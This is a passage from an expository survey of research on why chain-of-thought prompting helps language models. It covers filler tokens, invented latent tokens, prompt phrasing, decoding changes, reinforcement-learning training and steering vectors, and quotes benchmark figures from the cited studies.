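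Like blank tokens, the second copy adds no serial depth. It probably helps because no position can attend to later ones, so the network can use the question while processing the start of the prompt only in the second copy. The same layers could therefore already do the NameIndex task, given a better-arranged prompt. A failed short answer shows the limit of a single pass only if this kind of failure has been ruled out, and the comparisons by Kurtulush and by Sprague and colleagues did not include a repeated prompt.

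### Facts that take no steps to work out

Newer models complicate the first prediction because written reasoning helps them recall single facts, which requires no calculation. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) gives the example of where the band Oasis played its first show. It found that reasoning improved Gemini-3-Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3. The paper's interpretation is that the model has stored the facts and reasoning helps to find them.

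Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, gave three models up to 100 attempts at each question, with reasoning on and with it off. They counted a question as within reach if any attempt succeeded. Simple one-fact questions made up all of one question set and about 90% of the other. Reasoning put more questions within reach for every model on both sets, in some cases nearly twice as many. Questions labelled complex did not benefit more than simple ones, though there were few of them and the estimates are rough.

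The model must have had these facts in its weights, because no amount of calculation can produce the venue of a concert that it has never stored. That alone would suggest withheld effort, but the model seems to have had no practical access to many of the facts when it answered directly. If it had merely been careless with its first answer, it should have found the right one at least once in 100 direct attempts, and for many questions it did not. Retrieving a fact may itself take more than one pass, or the model may need to write down related facts first. Gekhman and colleagues find evidence for both.

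The small gains that Sprague and colleagues found on knowledge questions do not necessarily conflict with this. Most of those tests were multiple-choice, so the model only had to recognise the right answer. The models were also older and had less training in writing long chains of reasoning.

### Tasks where written steps lower accuracy

People sometimes do worse when they have to put their thinking into words. For example, witnesses who describe a face may then find it harder to pick out. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) gave language models six tasks of this kind from psychology. Written steps clearly hurt performance on three of them.

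In one task, the model sees 15 strings of letters generated by hidden rules and decides whether a new string follows them. GPT-4o got 87.5% right when it answered directly and 64.4% when it wrote out steps. Guessing would get 50%. Most of the other models lost between 2 and 9 points with steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained slightly. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before it answers, scored 57.7% on a subset where GPT-4o scored 94.0% answering directly, though this compares two different models.

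The second harmful task was matching photographs of faces. All six models that Liu and colleagues tested did worse with steps, and GPT-4o's score fell from 64.0% to 51.2%. The third task, learning the labels of ten vehicles with feedback after every guess, shows most clearly how steps do harm. One feature predicted the label correctly for eight of the ten vehicles, and each vehicle also had a unique licence plate. Answering directly, GPT-4o learned all ten labels in an average of 2.9 rounds. With steps it took 12.5 rounds, often failed to finish within the 15 allowed, and levelled off at eight correct, the same number that the one feature predicted.

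When the prompt explicitly told the models to match licence plates, they did as well with written steps as without, so writing steps was not harmful in itself. The models had worked out a simple rule and kept applying it when they only needed to look up the earlier answer.

Effects on the other three tasks were mixed. Written steps raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting contradictions in one set of statements from 53.2% to 93.9%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 73.2% to 68.2%. Liu and colleagues picked tasks where they expected written steps to hurt, so their results show that the harm is real but don't measure how common it is.

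Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, found a similar loss across nine sets of puzzles in which a model sees example inputs and outputs and must work out the output for a new input. Averaged over 16 models, direct answers were 5.1 points more accurate than answers given after written steps. Part of the loss came from the position of the steps, which separate the examples from the answer. When the researchers moved the same text in front of the examples, accuracy improved substantially but remained below that of direct answers.

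The models were also worse at stating a rule than at applying one they were given. On a small invented language, they answered 16.65% of questions correctly with steps, but they both found the right rule and applied it successfully on only 5.32%. Many of the correct answers therefore cannot have come from the written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the network still recognises patterns internally, much as it does when answering directly, and that poor written reasoning interferes with this.

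The harm also occurs in newer models and on tasks other than pattern puzzles, but not consistently. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) reported that step-by-step prompting substantially reduced PaLM-2's accuracy on plain addition. In *BrainBench* (2026), a common-sense test, extended reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker means but hurt on some trick questions about physics, where the first intuition was sometimes right. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) found that reasoning helped little or hurt when models had to perceive what is in an image. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) links longer reasoning to failure on questions about other people's beliefs. Models may reason longer because a question is hard, but the paper also found that limiting the length of the reasoning helped.

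These results are compatible with the computation account, in which written steps make longer calculations possible but the model may not always use the extra passes well. Writing down a wrong rule can also lead the model to a different answer from the one it would otherwise have given. But the losses do rule out a simple version of that account, in which more passes always mean better answers. They fit particularly badly with the idea that "think step by step" just makes a model try harder, because more effort should not have lowered GPT-4o's score on strings of letters by 23 points. The prompt seems to change the method the model uses, and whether that helps depends on the task.

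These cases come closer to showing an unused ability than the juggler question does. GPT-4o sometimes writes out steps and misjudges a string that it would have judged correctly if it had answered immediately. A prompt that asks for less writing fixes the mistake, and added computation can't explain the improvement.

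## Experiments that separate extra tokens from written reasoning

A model that writes out its steps has extra positions at which to compute, can feed results back to itself through the tokens it writes, and can read useful content such as "there are 8 golf balls". Any of these could make it more accurate than a model that answers at once, but only feeding results back adds serial depth.

Researchers separate the advantages of step-by-step prompting by keeping some and removing others. The usual control puts filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, before the answer. Like the blank tokens in the padding theorems, filler adds room for parallel computation but does not add sequential steps.

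The table lists what each control leaves the model with when it answers:

| Text before the answer | Extra positions | Results fed back | Useful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or steps only after the answer | No | No | No |
| Fixed filler | Yes | No | No |
| The question a second time | Yes | No | Nothing new |
| An equation | A few | Yes | Some |
| Steps cut short | Fewer | Some | Some |
| Steps with a mistake inserted | Yes | Yes | Partly wrong |
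| Invented tokens that the model chooses | Yes | Yes | None in words |
| Full written steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Dots, equations and steps that come too late

Wei and colleagues ran three of these controls in 2022 on LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. They gave it a few solved examples followed by a new question, so that it would copy the examples' format. In the first control, the examples had a row of dots before each answer, with one dot for every character in the equation that solves the problem. In the second, they had the equation itself before the answer, and in the third, they had the reasoning steps after the answer.

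SVAMP and MAWPS in the table are sets of mostly easier word problems. In the coin puzzle, a coin starts heads up, each person either flips it or doesn't, and the model must say whether it is still heads up.

| Format of the examples | GSM8K | SVAMP | MAWPS | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 29.5% | 43.2% | 49.0% |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 28.0% | 41.3% | 50.7% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 35.1% | 50.1% | – |
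| Answer, then steps | 6.1% | 30.7% | 43.6% | 50.2% |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3% | 36.7% | 57.9% | 99.6% |

Dots did not help on any of the four tasks. On GSM8K they had little room to help, since LaMDA was a weak model and even writing out full steps raised its score by only 8 points.

Putting the answer before the reasoning in the examples tests whether the model was withholding effort. These examples contained the same worked solutions, so if seeing careful reasoning were enough to bring out that effort, LaMDA's answers should have improved. They stayed about the same, and the steps helped only when the model wrote them before the answer. The test is imperfect because examples that open with an answer may also encourage a quick one.

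Equations helped on the easier sets but not on GSM8K. In one GSM8K problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a table-tennis session and 25% more in the second 20 minutes. LaMDA wrote "(4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6". It took 25% of the 20 minutes instead of 25% of the 4 points, and it also miscalculated, since the expression equals 9, which happens to be the right answer. When it wrote full sentences, it worked out that Mike scored 5 points in the second half and 9 in total. Wei and colleagues concluded that GSM8K stories are too hard for the model to turn directly into an equation.

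The coin puzzle shows the largest gain from written steps, but a shortage of layers is unlikely to explain it. Only two people handle the coin, so the model has to combine two yes-or-no facts, which takes very little depth. LaMDA probably had enough layers but had not learned to combine the facts without writing out the steps.

### Replacing, cutting and corrupting the steps

A year later, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice sets. They collected 100 written solutions to each question, then replaced the text with dots, increasing the length in five-token steps from zero to that of the longest solution. Accuracy did not rise on any set and fell slightly on some.

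This null result is less general than it seems, because AQuA, a set of algebra problems, was the only set with a large gain for the dots to reproduce. Real steps raised accuracy by 15 points on AQuA, but by less than 5 on six of the other seven sets, and they lowered it on the seventh.

Lanham and colleagues also cut the written steps short and made the model answer from what was left. On AQuA, the model's answer with the full steps differed from its answer with no steps more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, the two answers differed less than 10% of the time.

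In another test, the researchers put a mistake into one step and let the model continue. In one AQuA question, 30% of an invented people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its working, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The model still had the extra tokens and could feed results back into later steps, but it followed the false content to a wrong answer.

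Averaged over the position of the mistake, mistakes in the steps changed the answer in roughly half of cases on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, but in only about 7% of cases on the easiest science set. Rewording the steps without changing their meaning had little effect on accuracy. The model therefore used the content of the steps on algebra. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the steps often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so using the steps does not guarantee a benefit.

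### Training networks to use blank tokens

These models had never learned to use a row of dots, so their failure did not show that dots are useless. *Think before you speak* (2023) describes a way to teach the skill during pre-training, by inserting a special pause token at random places in the training text. Training excludes predictions of the pause token itself, so the network learns to read pauses but not to write them. As summarised in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), models that had seen pauses throughout pre-training improved on a range of tests, while models that first saw them in fine-tuning had mixed results.

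Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, looked for a task on which dots should help. The network receives a list of numbers, such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, and must determine whether any three of them sum to zero when you add each digit position separately and drop the tens. Here 10, 73 and 27 do, because the first digits sum to 10 (1 + 7 + 2) and so do the second digits (0 + 3 + 7), which leaves 00.

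One attention layer compares only pairs, so it lacks the capacity to check every triple in a long list. The network can add a different pair of numbers at each dot, and the next layer can look for a third number that completes the triple. The network can handle all the pairs at once, so the task needs more parallel computation rather than a long series of steps.

Pfau and colleagues trained four-layer networks on ten million lists. When each list had six numbers, the networks could learn the task with or without dots. When each list had twelve, networks with dots reached 100% accuracy, while those without reached only 66%, close to chance, despite training for five times as long.

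The networks learned to use the dots only when half of the training examples contained written working that listed the sums of pairs in a fixed order, which a network can also compute in parallel. Networks trained on dots alone reached about 71% accuracy on lists of fourteen, no better than without dots. Written working in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they do in most human reasoning, failed to teach the skill in eight of nine runs. The networks had enough layers in all these cases, so this is another method that a network can carry out but struggles to learn.

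On a second task, the rule for decoding the numbers came only at the end of the prompt. Filler that repeated the numbers raised the best accuracy from 78.7% to 93.6%, close to the 95.1% that networks reached with written reasoning. Repeating the numbers probably helped for the same reason that repeating a whole prompt helped deployed models.

Pfau and colleagues noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common tests when given filler tokens. They thought language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from the filler, but that larger ones might.

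### Newer models that gain without special training

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reported that recent models could benefit from filler, or from a repetition of the problem, without being trained to use it. In one of his results, which Brauer and colleagues cite, Gemini 3 Pro answered questions that require three facts, each depending on the one before. Its accuracy rose from 18% when it had to answer directly to 34% with 300 counting tokens before the answer.

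Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, compared thirteen models on a thousand problems of each type. One task was to multiply two four-digit numbers. The other was to evaluate expressions with five to seven nested operations. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, and where the provider allowed it, the researchers wrote the start of the reply themselves so that only a number could follow. These are some of the results without filler and with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler:

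| Model | Nested arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% → 99.9% | 98.5% → 100% |

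The largest gain in the study, Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 61.7% to 91.7% on nested arithmetic, is probably not real. The researchers could not write the start of the model's reply to prevent it from writing out working. Instead, they discarded the roughly 90% of responses that contained working, which probably left the easier problems. Opus 4.5 scored 67.4% when they discarded responses with working and 57.0% when they prevented the working.

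The same reservation applies to GPT-5.5. But if its scores are roughly right, it can do almost all of this arithmetic without writing any steps, while Qwen3-235B solves only about a tenth of the nested problems. Model depth has grown only slowly, so a shortage of layers is unlikely to be the main reason other models fail here.

Brauer and colleagues tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, with dots, numbers or letters as filler. Their tasks included:

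- **One fact and a sum.** What is the age at which Mozart died, plus 93? DeepSeek V3 rose from 54% to 72%.
- **Two facts and a sum.** What is the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon? DeepSeek V3 rose from 21% to 24% and Kimi K2 from 27% to 36%.
- **A fact and a letter.** What is the last letter of the capital of Haryana, a state in India? DeepSeek V3 rose from 61% to 70% and Kimi K2 from 69% to 75%.
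- **A chain of equations.** If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? (Each pair of letters is a single variable.) DeepSeek V3 rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%.

The result on the chain of equations is the most surprising because the steps depend on one another, with values running from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and 164. Filler adds no serial depth, so DeepSeek V3 must have enough layers for the questions it got right only with filler. These make up at least 30% of the questions on this task, and the missing serial depth proposed by the computation account cannot explain why the model failed them without filler. They are not clear cases of withheld effort either, because the filler gave the network more parallel computation.

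According to Baherwani and colleagues, the gain from filler is small compared with the gain from written steps on the same problems. The computation account predicts this because written steps add serial depth as well as extra tokens. The learnability account also predicts it, because ordinary text contains many worked solutions for a model to learn from and few rows of dots that lead to an answer. Longer chains of equations would be a better test. If depth is the limit, filler should stop helping once the chain needs more sequential steps than the model's layers can perform, while written steps should continue to help.

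### What the network computes at the filler positions

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to look inside the networks. This technique takes a vector from an intermediate layer and applies the final operation that normally chooses the next token, which shows the word or number closest to that vector.

On the two-fact sums, the first number appeared at the early filler positions, the second at later ones, and the total in the last layers, just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got a sum wrong, both numbers were usually still there but the total was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

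The vectors could be a by-product that the answer does not depend on. To check this, the researchers took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the stored vectors at the filler positions from the first question into the second. On average, this raised the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th in the network's ranking of possible next tokens, and in 13% of cases the network gave that answer. The same procedure worked on the chain of equations, although it more often spoiled the answer than replaced it.

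Brauer and colleagues also used the chain of equations to compare filler with written steps. With no filler, the intermediate values formed one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they formed in the same order of layers but across many positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Brauer and colleagues conclude that filler resembles a written derivation less than it resembles an ordinary single pass spread over more positions. This is what one would expect if filler adds room but no depth. They caution that the comparison is visual and covers only one task.

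Earlier studies of recall without filler, which Brauer and colleagues summarise, give more direct evidence about depth. To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a model must first identify the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then recall his mother. In 2024 Eden Biran and colleagues found that models tend to identify the first person in early layers and look up the second in later ones. Copying a vector from a late layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers.

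Copying the vector back gives the network another run through some of its layers, much as a written token does. Where this corrected the answer, the model had stored both facts but had too few useful layers left after retrieving the first to retrieve the second. This supports the computation account for two-step recall, but only for those weights. A network that identified the singer in an earlier layer, or also stored facts about people in its later layers, might complete both steps in one pass.

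### Filler as a cue

Besides adding positions, filler moves the answer further from the question and changes where the network attends. It may also cue the model to respond differently. For these reasons, Baherwani and colleagues do not attribute the gains to extra computation alone.

One of their tests justifies the reservation. Qwen3-235B multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 57.3% of the time with no examples and no filler. Adding counting tokens as filler raised accuracy to 60.9%. The researchers then blocked the filler positions from attending to anything earlier, including the question, and accuracy was still 60.7%. The model could not have worked on the problem at positions with no access to the question, so this gain must have come from something else.

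The choice of filler also affects accuracy more than it would if only the extra token positions mattered. With no examples in the prompt, random numbers and the digits of pi lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy at multiplication, but with ten examples they raised it. The accuracy of a larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, fell from 90.6% to zero when the filler was a list of animals, because the model produced long text instead of short answers. DeepSeek V3 was less sensitive to the choice of filler. Dots, numbers and letters helped it about equally, while scrambled sequences of numbers or letters gave results about 10 points lower.

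Other tests suggest that some models do use filler to work on the question. Filler placed before the question cannot attend to it, so it cannot help directly. Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised Claude Opus 4.5's scores by 8.9 points on multiplication and 6.7 on nested arithmetic. Repeating it before the question raised the multiplication score by 1.6 points and lowered the arithmetic score by 1.6. If the filler were only a general signal to take care, it should have helped in either place. Leaving out the instruction that mentioned the filler made almost no difference. Brauer and colleagues also found no gain from filler before the question, and their transplants show that DeepSeek V3's answers depend on what the filler positions contain.

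Both kinds of effect therefore occur, and the mix seems to vary with the model and task. Baherwani and colleagues also tried to train Qwen3-235B to use filler better, first with examples and then with rewards for correct answers. Neither method gave it a benefit that lasted at test time. This fits the difficulty Pfau and colleagues had with small networks. Nobody has explained how some larger models learned to use filler from ordinary training.

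### Feeding results back without words

Filler removes both the feedback and the useful content of written steps, so it cannot show which of the two the steps depend on. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) keep the feedback but remove the words. They gave models a vocabulary of 64 invented tokens with no initial meaning and trained the models to write up to 128 tokens from it before answering. Because the model chooses each token and reads it back, the sequence can carry results from one pass to the next.

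Training starts from ordinary written solutions. At first, the model can attend to the written steps while it processes the invented tokens, but when it produces the answer it can attend only to the question and those tokens. Any help from the steps must therefore pass through the invented tokens. The model then practises generating the invented tokens from the question alone, and a final stage rewards sequences that lead to good answers.

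These are the scores of Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The token counts include the answer:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens written or inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, writing ordinary steps | 82.4% | 1,205 |
| Fixed pause tokens | 78.6% | 142 |
| Written steps gradually removed in training | 88.6% | 169 |
| Invented tokens | 90.8% | 144 |
| Further training with ordinary steps | 92.6% | 1,671 |

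The invented tokens beat the pause tokens by 12 points at about the same length, and came within 2 points of full written steps. This suggests that a model doesn't need readable words if it can feed results back. However, the model with invented tokens also had much more elaborate training. The model that had learned to do without written steps scored only 2 points lower than the one with invented tokens, so much of the improvement may come from training rather than feedback.

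The score with pause tokens is also surprisingly high. If 128 of the 142 tokens were pauses, the model had about 14 left for its answer. In Kurtulush's test, a slightly smaller and older Qwen model did far worse on similar problems when it had to answer directly. Better training and earlier exposure to the problems may each explain part of the difference.

Ramji and colleagues also shuffled the invented tokens in one version before the model answered. Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, so some answers depend on the order of the tokens. But the model still solved most of the problems with its intermediate results out of order, and for those it may have needed little or no serial feedback.

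## Evidence that prompts draw out an ability to reason that was already there

Step-by-step prompting first gets the model to write out steps, and those steps then lead it to a better answer. Similarly, someone who gets 47 × 86 wrong in their head may already know how to work it out on paper. Reminding them to use a pencil draws out that skill, but they reach 4,042 because of what they write down.

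The best evidence for the withheld-effort account concerns the first event, whereas the controls with filler and invented tokens concerned the second. This evidence suggests that many models could already write useful steps before they were asked to, and that a slight prompt is often enough to make them do so.

### A choice of opening words

Kojima and colleagues compared 16 opening phrases on MultiArith, the easier set of multi-step problems, using text-davinci-002. After each phrase, the model could write up to 128 tokens before it had to give a number. These are the results for eleven of the phrases:

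| Opening phrase | Kind | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model gives the number at once) | – | 17.7% |
| "Let's think step by step." | Encouraging | 78.7% |
| "First," | Encouraging | 77.3% |
| "Let's think about this logically." | Encouraging | 74.5% |
| "Let's think" | Encouraging | 57.5% |
| "The answer is after the proof." | Encouraging | 45.7% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | Misleading | 18.8% |
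| "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer." | Misleading | 18.7% |
| "By using the fact that the earth is round," | Misleading | 9.3% |
| "By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby." | Irrelevant | 17.5% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | Irrelevant | 15.5% |
| "It's a beautiful day." | Irrelevant | 13.1% |

The prompt "First," contains no request for effort or care, yet it worked almost as well as "Let's think step by step." This is probably because a text that opens with "First," usually goes on to set out several points in order. That explanation fits the suggestion by Chen and colleagues that a model continues its prompt in the manner of its training data. It fits less well with the idea that a model tries harder when asked.

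After the irrelevant phrase "It's a beautiful day", the model had the same 128 tokens available as after "Let's think step by step", but it did no better than when it answered at once. The model had to use the tokens to work on the problem, not just have them available.

The phrases also change how much the model writes. In one of Kojima and colleagues' sample problems, Megan has 11 pieces of candy from neighbours and 5 from her sister, and she eats 8 a day. Answering directly, the model said the candy would last 3 days. After "Let's think step by step", it wrote four sentences, found the total of 16 and correctly answered 2. After "Don't think. Just feel.", it wrote one sentence and answered 8. That phrase may score badly partly because the model writes so little after it.

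Length does not fully explain the results, even for this one problem. After "The answer is after the proof", the model reached the right answer with two short equations. When the phrase called for an incorrect answer, the model wrote about 65 words, as many as after the plain version, and answered 4 days. One sample per phrase is not enough to tell how much of the overall difference in accuracy comes from length.

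Smaller models gained little from the step-by-step phrase. Accuracy rose steeply with size when models wrote steps, but hardly rose when they answered directly. The larger models had therefore learned something that the smaller ones lacked, and their direct answers barely showed it. This is good evidence that the larger models had a hidden skill, although that skill is writing steps.

### Steps that appear without a prompt

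A phrase such as "Let's think step by step" might still give the model information about how to approach the task. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) therefore removed the phrase and changed only how the program picks tokens. They gave pre-trained models a question followed by a label marking the start of an answer.

Under greedy decoding, the simplest method, the program always takes the token with the highest probability. Wang and Zhou changed this at one point only:

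1. They took the ten most probable first tokens, not just the top one.
2. They continued from each of the ten with greedy decoding, which gave ten complete responses.
3. They kept the response with the highest confidence in its final answer.

They measured confidence by comparing the two most probable tokens at each position of the final answer:

confidence = average of (probability of the top token − probability of the runner-up)

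In one GSM8K problem, a customer buys 16 glasses. Each costs $5, but every second glass costs 60% of that price, so the total is 8 × $5 + 8 × $3 = $64. With greedy decoding, PaLM-2 L, a large Google model, immediately answered "$60.00", with a confidence of 0.03. When decoding started from the tenth most probable first token instead, the model wrote a worked solution and reached 64, with a confidence of 0.99.

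On the first 100 GSM8K problems, the most confident of the ten responses contained written steps 88% of the time. Choosing by confidence therefore mostly meant choosing a response with steps. These are the scores on the full test:

| Method | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 L |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Ten random samples, most common answer | 12.9% | 40.6% |
| Ten first tokens, most confident answer | 25.1% | 63.2% |
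| Step-by-step prompt, greedy decoding | 17.5% | 75.1% |
| Step-by-step prompt and ten first tokens | 40.2% | 78.6% |

Random sampling helped little because nearly all the samples still began with a direct answer. The gain also depended on how the response was chosen from the ten attempts. On the first 100 problems, picking the response by confidence in its answer gave 72% accuracy, while picking the one with the highest overall probability gave 37%, below the 44% from greedy decoding.

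After instruction training, which included many worked solutions, PaLM-2 L scored 67.8% with greedy decoding. The version without instruction training came within five points of that when a different first token was chosen. Much of the gain from instruction training on this test may therefore have come from a tendency to start with steps. Wang and Zhou suggest that pre-trained models lack this tendency because most questions in their training text are simple enough to answer immediately.

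These experiments let the model write freely, so they are good evidence only for the weaker form of the withheld-effort account, in which the model could have written out steps but did not. In the glasses problem, the direct responses that Wang and Zhou list all gave 60, with low confidence. Both facts count against the idea that the network had already worked out 64 but failed to report it.

The hidden skill was limited to short problems. In the coin puzzle, the new decoding method raised PaLM-2 L's accuracy from 70% to 94% with two possible flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four. Guessing would get about 50%. Wang and Zhou found correct working among the ten responses much less often when a solution took three or more steps than when it took one or two. The model could write out the process step by step but lost track of the current state. They conclude that on such tasks, solved examples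 in the prompt teach the model a method, such as noting the state after every step, as well as drawing out a skill.

### Examples that reason badly

If solved examples mainly teach a model how to reason, faulty ones should ruin its answers. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested this by putting faulty reasoning into the examples in a standard prompt. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct working adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35, which leaves 39. The faulty version subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

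Text-davinci-002 scored as follows on 800 GSM8K problems:

| Worked examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answers only | 15.4% |
| Correct steps | 48.5% |
| Invalid steps | 39.5% |
| Correct steps in scrambled order | 23.1% |
| Steps unrelated to the question | 11.0% |

When the model reached the right answer after seeing invalid examples, its own steps were almost always sound. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to reason in pre-training, and that the examples mainly showed it what form the answer should take. They describe the invalid examples as keeping over 80% of the performance. But the model scores 15.4% without any steps, so comparing the gains is more informative. The invalid examples kept 24 of the 33 points gained, or 73%.

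Newer models seem to depend even less on the examples. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, a 2023 paper that repeated the test, found that invalid examples barely changed the accuracy of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that GPT-4 still solved 89.5% of GSM8K problems with them.

Kojima and colleagues found a more limited version of the same effect when the prompt's examples came from another subject. Solved common-sense questions, which contained no arithmetic, raised accuracy on AQuA algebra problems from 22.4% to 31.9%. Both sets of questions were multiple-choice. On MultiArith, where the answer is a number, the same examples raised accuracy only to 27.0%, far less than "Let's think step by step" did.

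The last two rows of the table are relevant to the second event. All the examples with steps encourage the model to write something before it answers, but accuracy ranges from 11.0% to 48.5%. After the unrelated examples, the model wrote steps, but not the ones that would have helped. Its text contained only 9.6% of the intermediate numbers that the problems required, compared with 43.9% after the correct examples, and it did worse than with no steps.

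### Phrases found by search

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, automated the search for a good phrase. One model proposed instructions, and a second model tried them on a sample of GSM8K training problems. The first model then saw the 20 best instructions so far with their scores and proposed new ones. With PaLM 2-L as the model being tested, these phrases gave the following scores on the GSM8K test set:

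| Opening phrase | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." | 49.4% |
| "Let's solve the problem." | 60.8% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8% |
| "Break this down." | 79.9% |
| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | 80.2% |

Three of these phrases ask for steps in nearly the same words, but their scores differ by up to 31 points. The test has 1,319 problems, so chance would account for only two or three points. Yang and colleagues used test scores to choose which phrases to report, which makes those phrases look slightly better than they are.

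If all three phrases led the model to write steps, writing steps cannot by itself explain the difference in scores. One phrase may produce steps more reliably than another, or produce more or better steps. "Take a deep breath" might work because similar words tend to introduce careful explanations in the training text. Distinguishing these possibilities would require examining the length and content of the responses as well as the scores.

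The choice of phrase mattered much less for text-bison, a related model with instruction training. It scored 56.8% without a phrase, 64.4% with "Let's think step by step" and 68.5% with the best phrase the search found. These scores span 12 points, compared with 46 for PaLM 2-L, as one would expect if instruction training had already taught the model to write steps without being asked.

A later paper, *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), did compare reasoning of different lengths. Its prompts asked for reasoning in different forms, such as bullet points, numbers only, text without spaces, or Chinese. Almost all of them fell on the same curve relating accuracy to the number of tokens the model wrote, so the form made little difference at a given length. Estimates of how many tokens each problem requires also predicted accuracy on MATH-500 well.

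A prompt may therefore work largely by changing how much the model writes, as the computation account predicts. But these prompts all asked for some form of real reasoning. Long texts with irrelevant or deliberately wrong steps did not help text-davinci-002, so the finding does not extend to them.

### What training adds to reasoning models

Today's reasoning models need no special phrase, because their developers have trained them to write long chains of thought. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at using those it already had as a base model, when it had only learned to predict text.

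The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. To see what the base model could already do, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

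Suppose the base model solves a problem in 2% of attempts and training raises this to 80%. Given 256 attempts, the base model already has a 99.4% chance of solving the problem at least once, so training can barely improve that figure. Training adds a new ability in this sense only if the model starts to solve problems that the base model fails even after a very large number of attempts.

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared base and trained models in this way. According to the summary of their results in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), standard training often improved the score on one attempt but did not extend the range of problems the model could solve in many attempts, and sometimes narrowed it. The later paper's explanation is that the model has no success to learn from when none of its sampled solutions to a problem is right.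 Training also concentrates probability on the solutions that work most often, so rare ones may disappear.

The same paper disputes that this is a limit of reinforcement learning in general. It argues that training can take a model beyond what its base model can do if something else first makes the hardest problems informative, and it proposes a curriculum to do this. The limit that Yue and colleagues found may therefore apply only to one way of training.

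A high pass@k can also overstate ability, because it counts lucky guesses. Random guessing on a four-option question would almost certainly produce the right answer at least once in 256 attempts. Problems with unusual numerical answers are a better test, and checking the working would be better still.

*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) tested whether trained models need their long thinking phase by prompting them to skip it and write a solution directly. As the number of attempts grew, the models matched or exceeded their performance with the thinking phase while using far fewer tokens. Separate attempts cannot pass results to one another, so they add no serial depth. The long thinking phase was therefore unnecessary for many of these problems, provided that someone could pick out the right attempt. But a solution can itself contain steps, so skipping the thinking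 phase is not the same as giving only an answer.

### Knowing how and knowing when

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked for the trained skills inside the base model. Their method had three parts:

1. They sorted the sentences a reasoning model writes into 5 to 15 kinds, according to the activity inside the network. The kinds correspond to operations such as checking a result, going back to an earlier point or setting a subgoal.
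2. For each kind, they found a vector that pushes the base model towards that operation when they add it to the network's internal vectors.
3. They let the base model solve problems. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, they identified the operation it was carrying out and added the matching vector.

Adding vectors to the base model at only about 5 to 12% of tokens, without changing its weights, closed an average of 76% of the performance gap between base and trained model for four models trained by reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, the 32-billion-parameter base model's score rose from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for its trained version. Adding random vectors instead made the base model worse.

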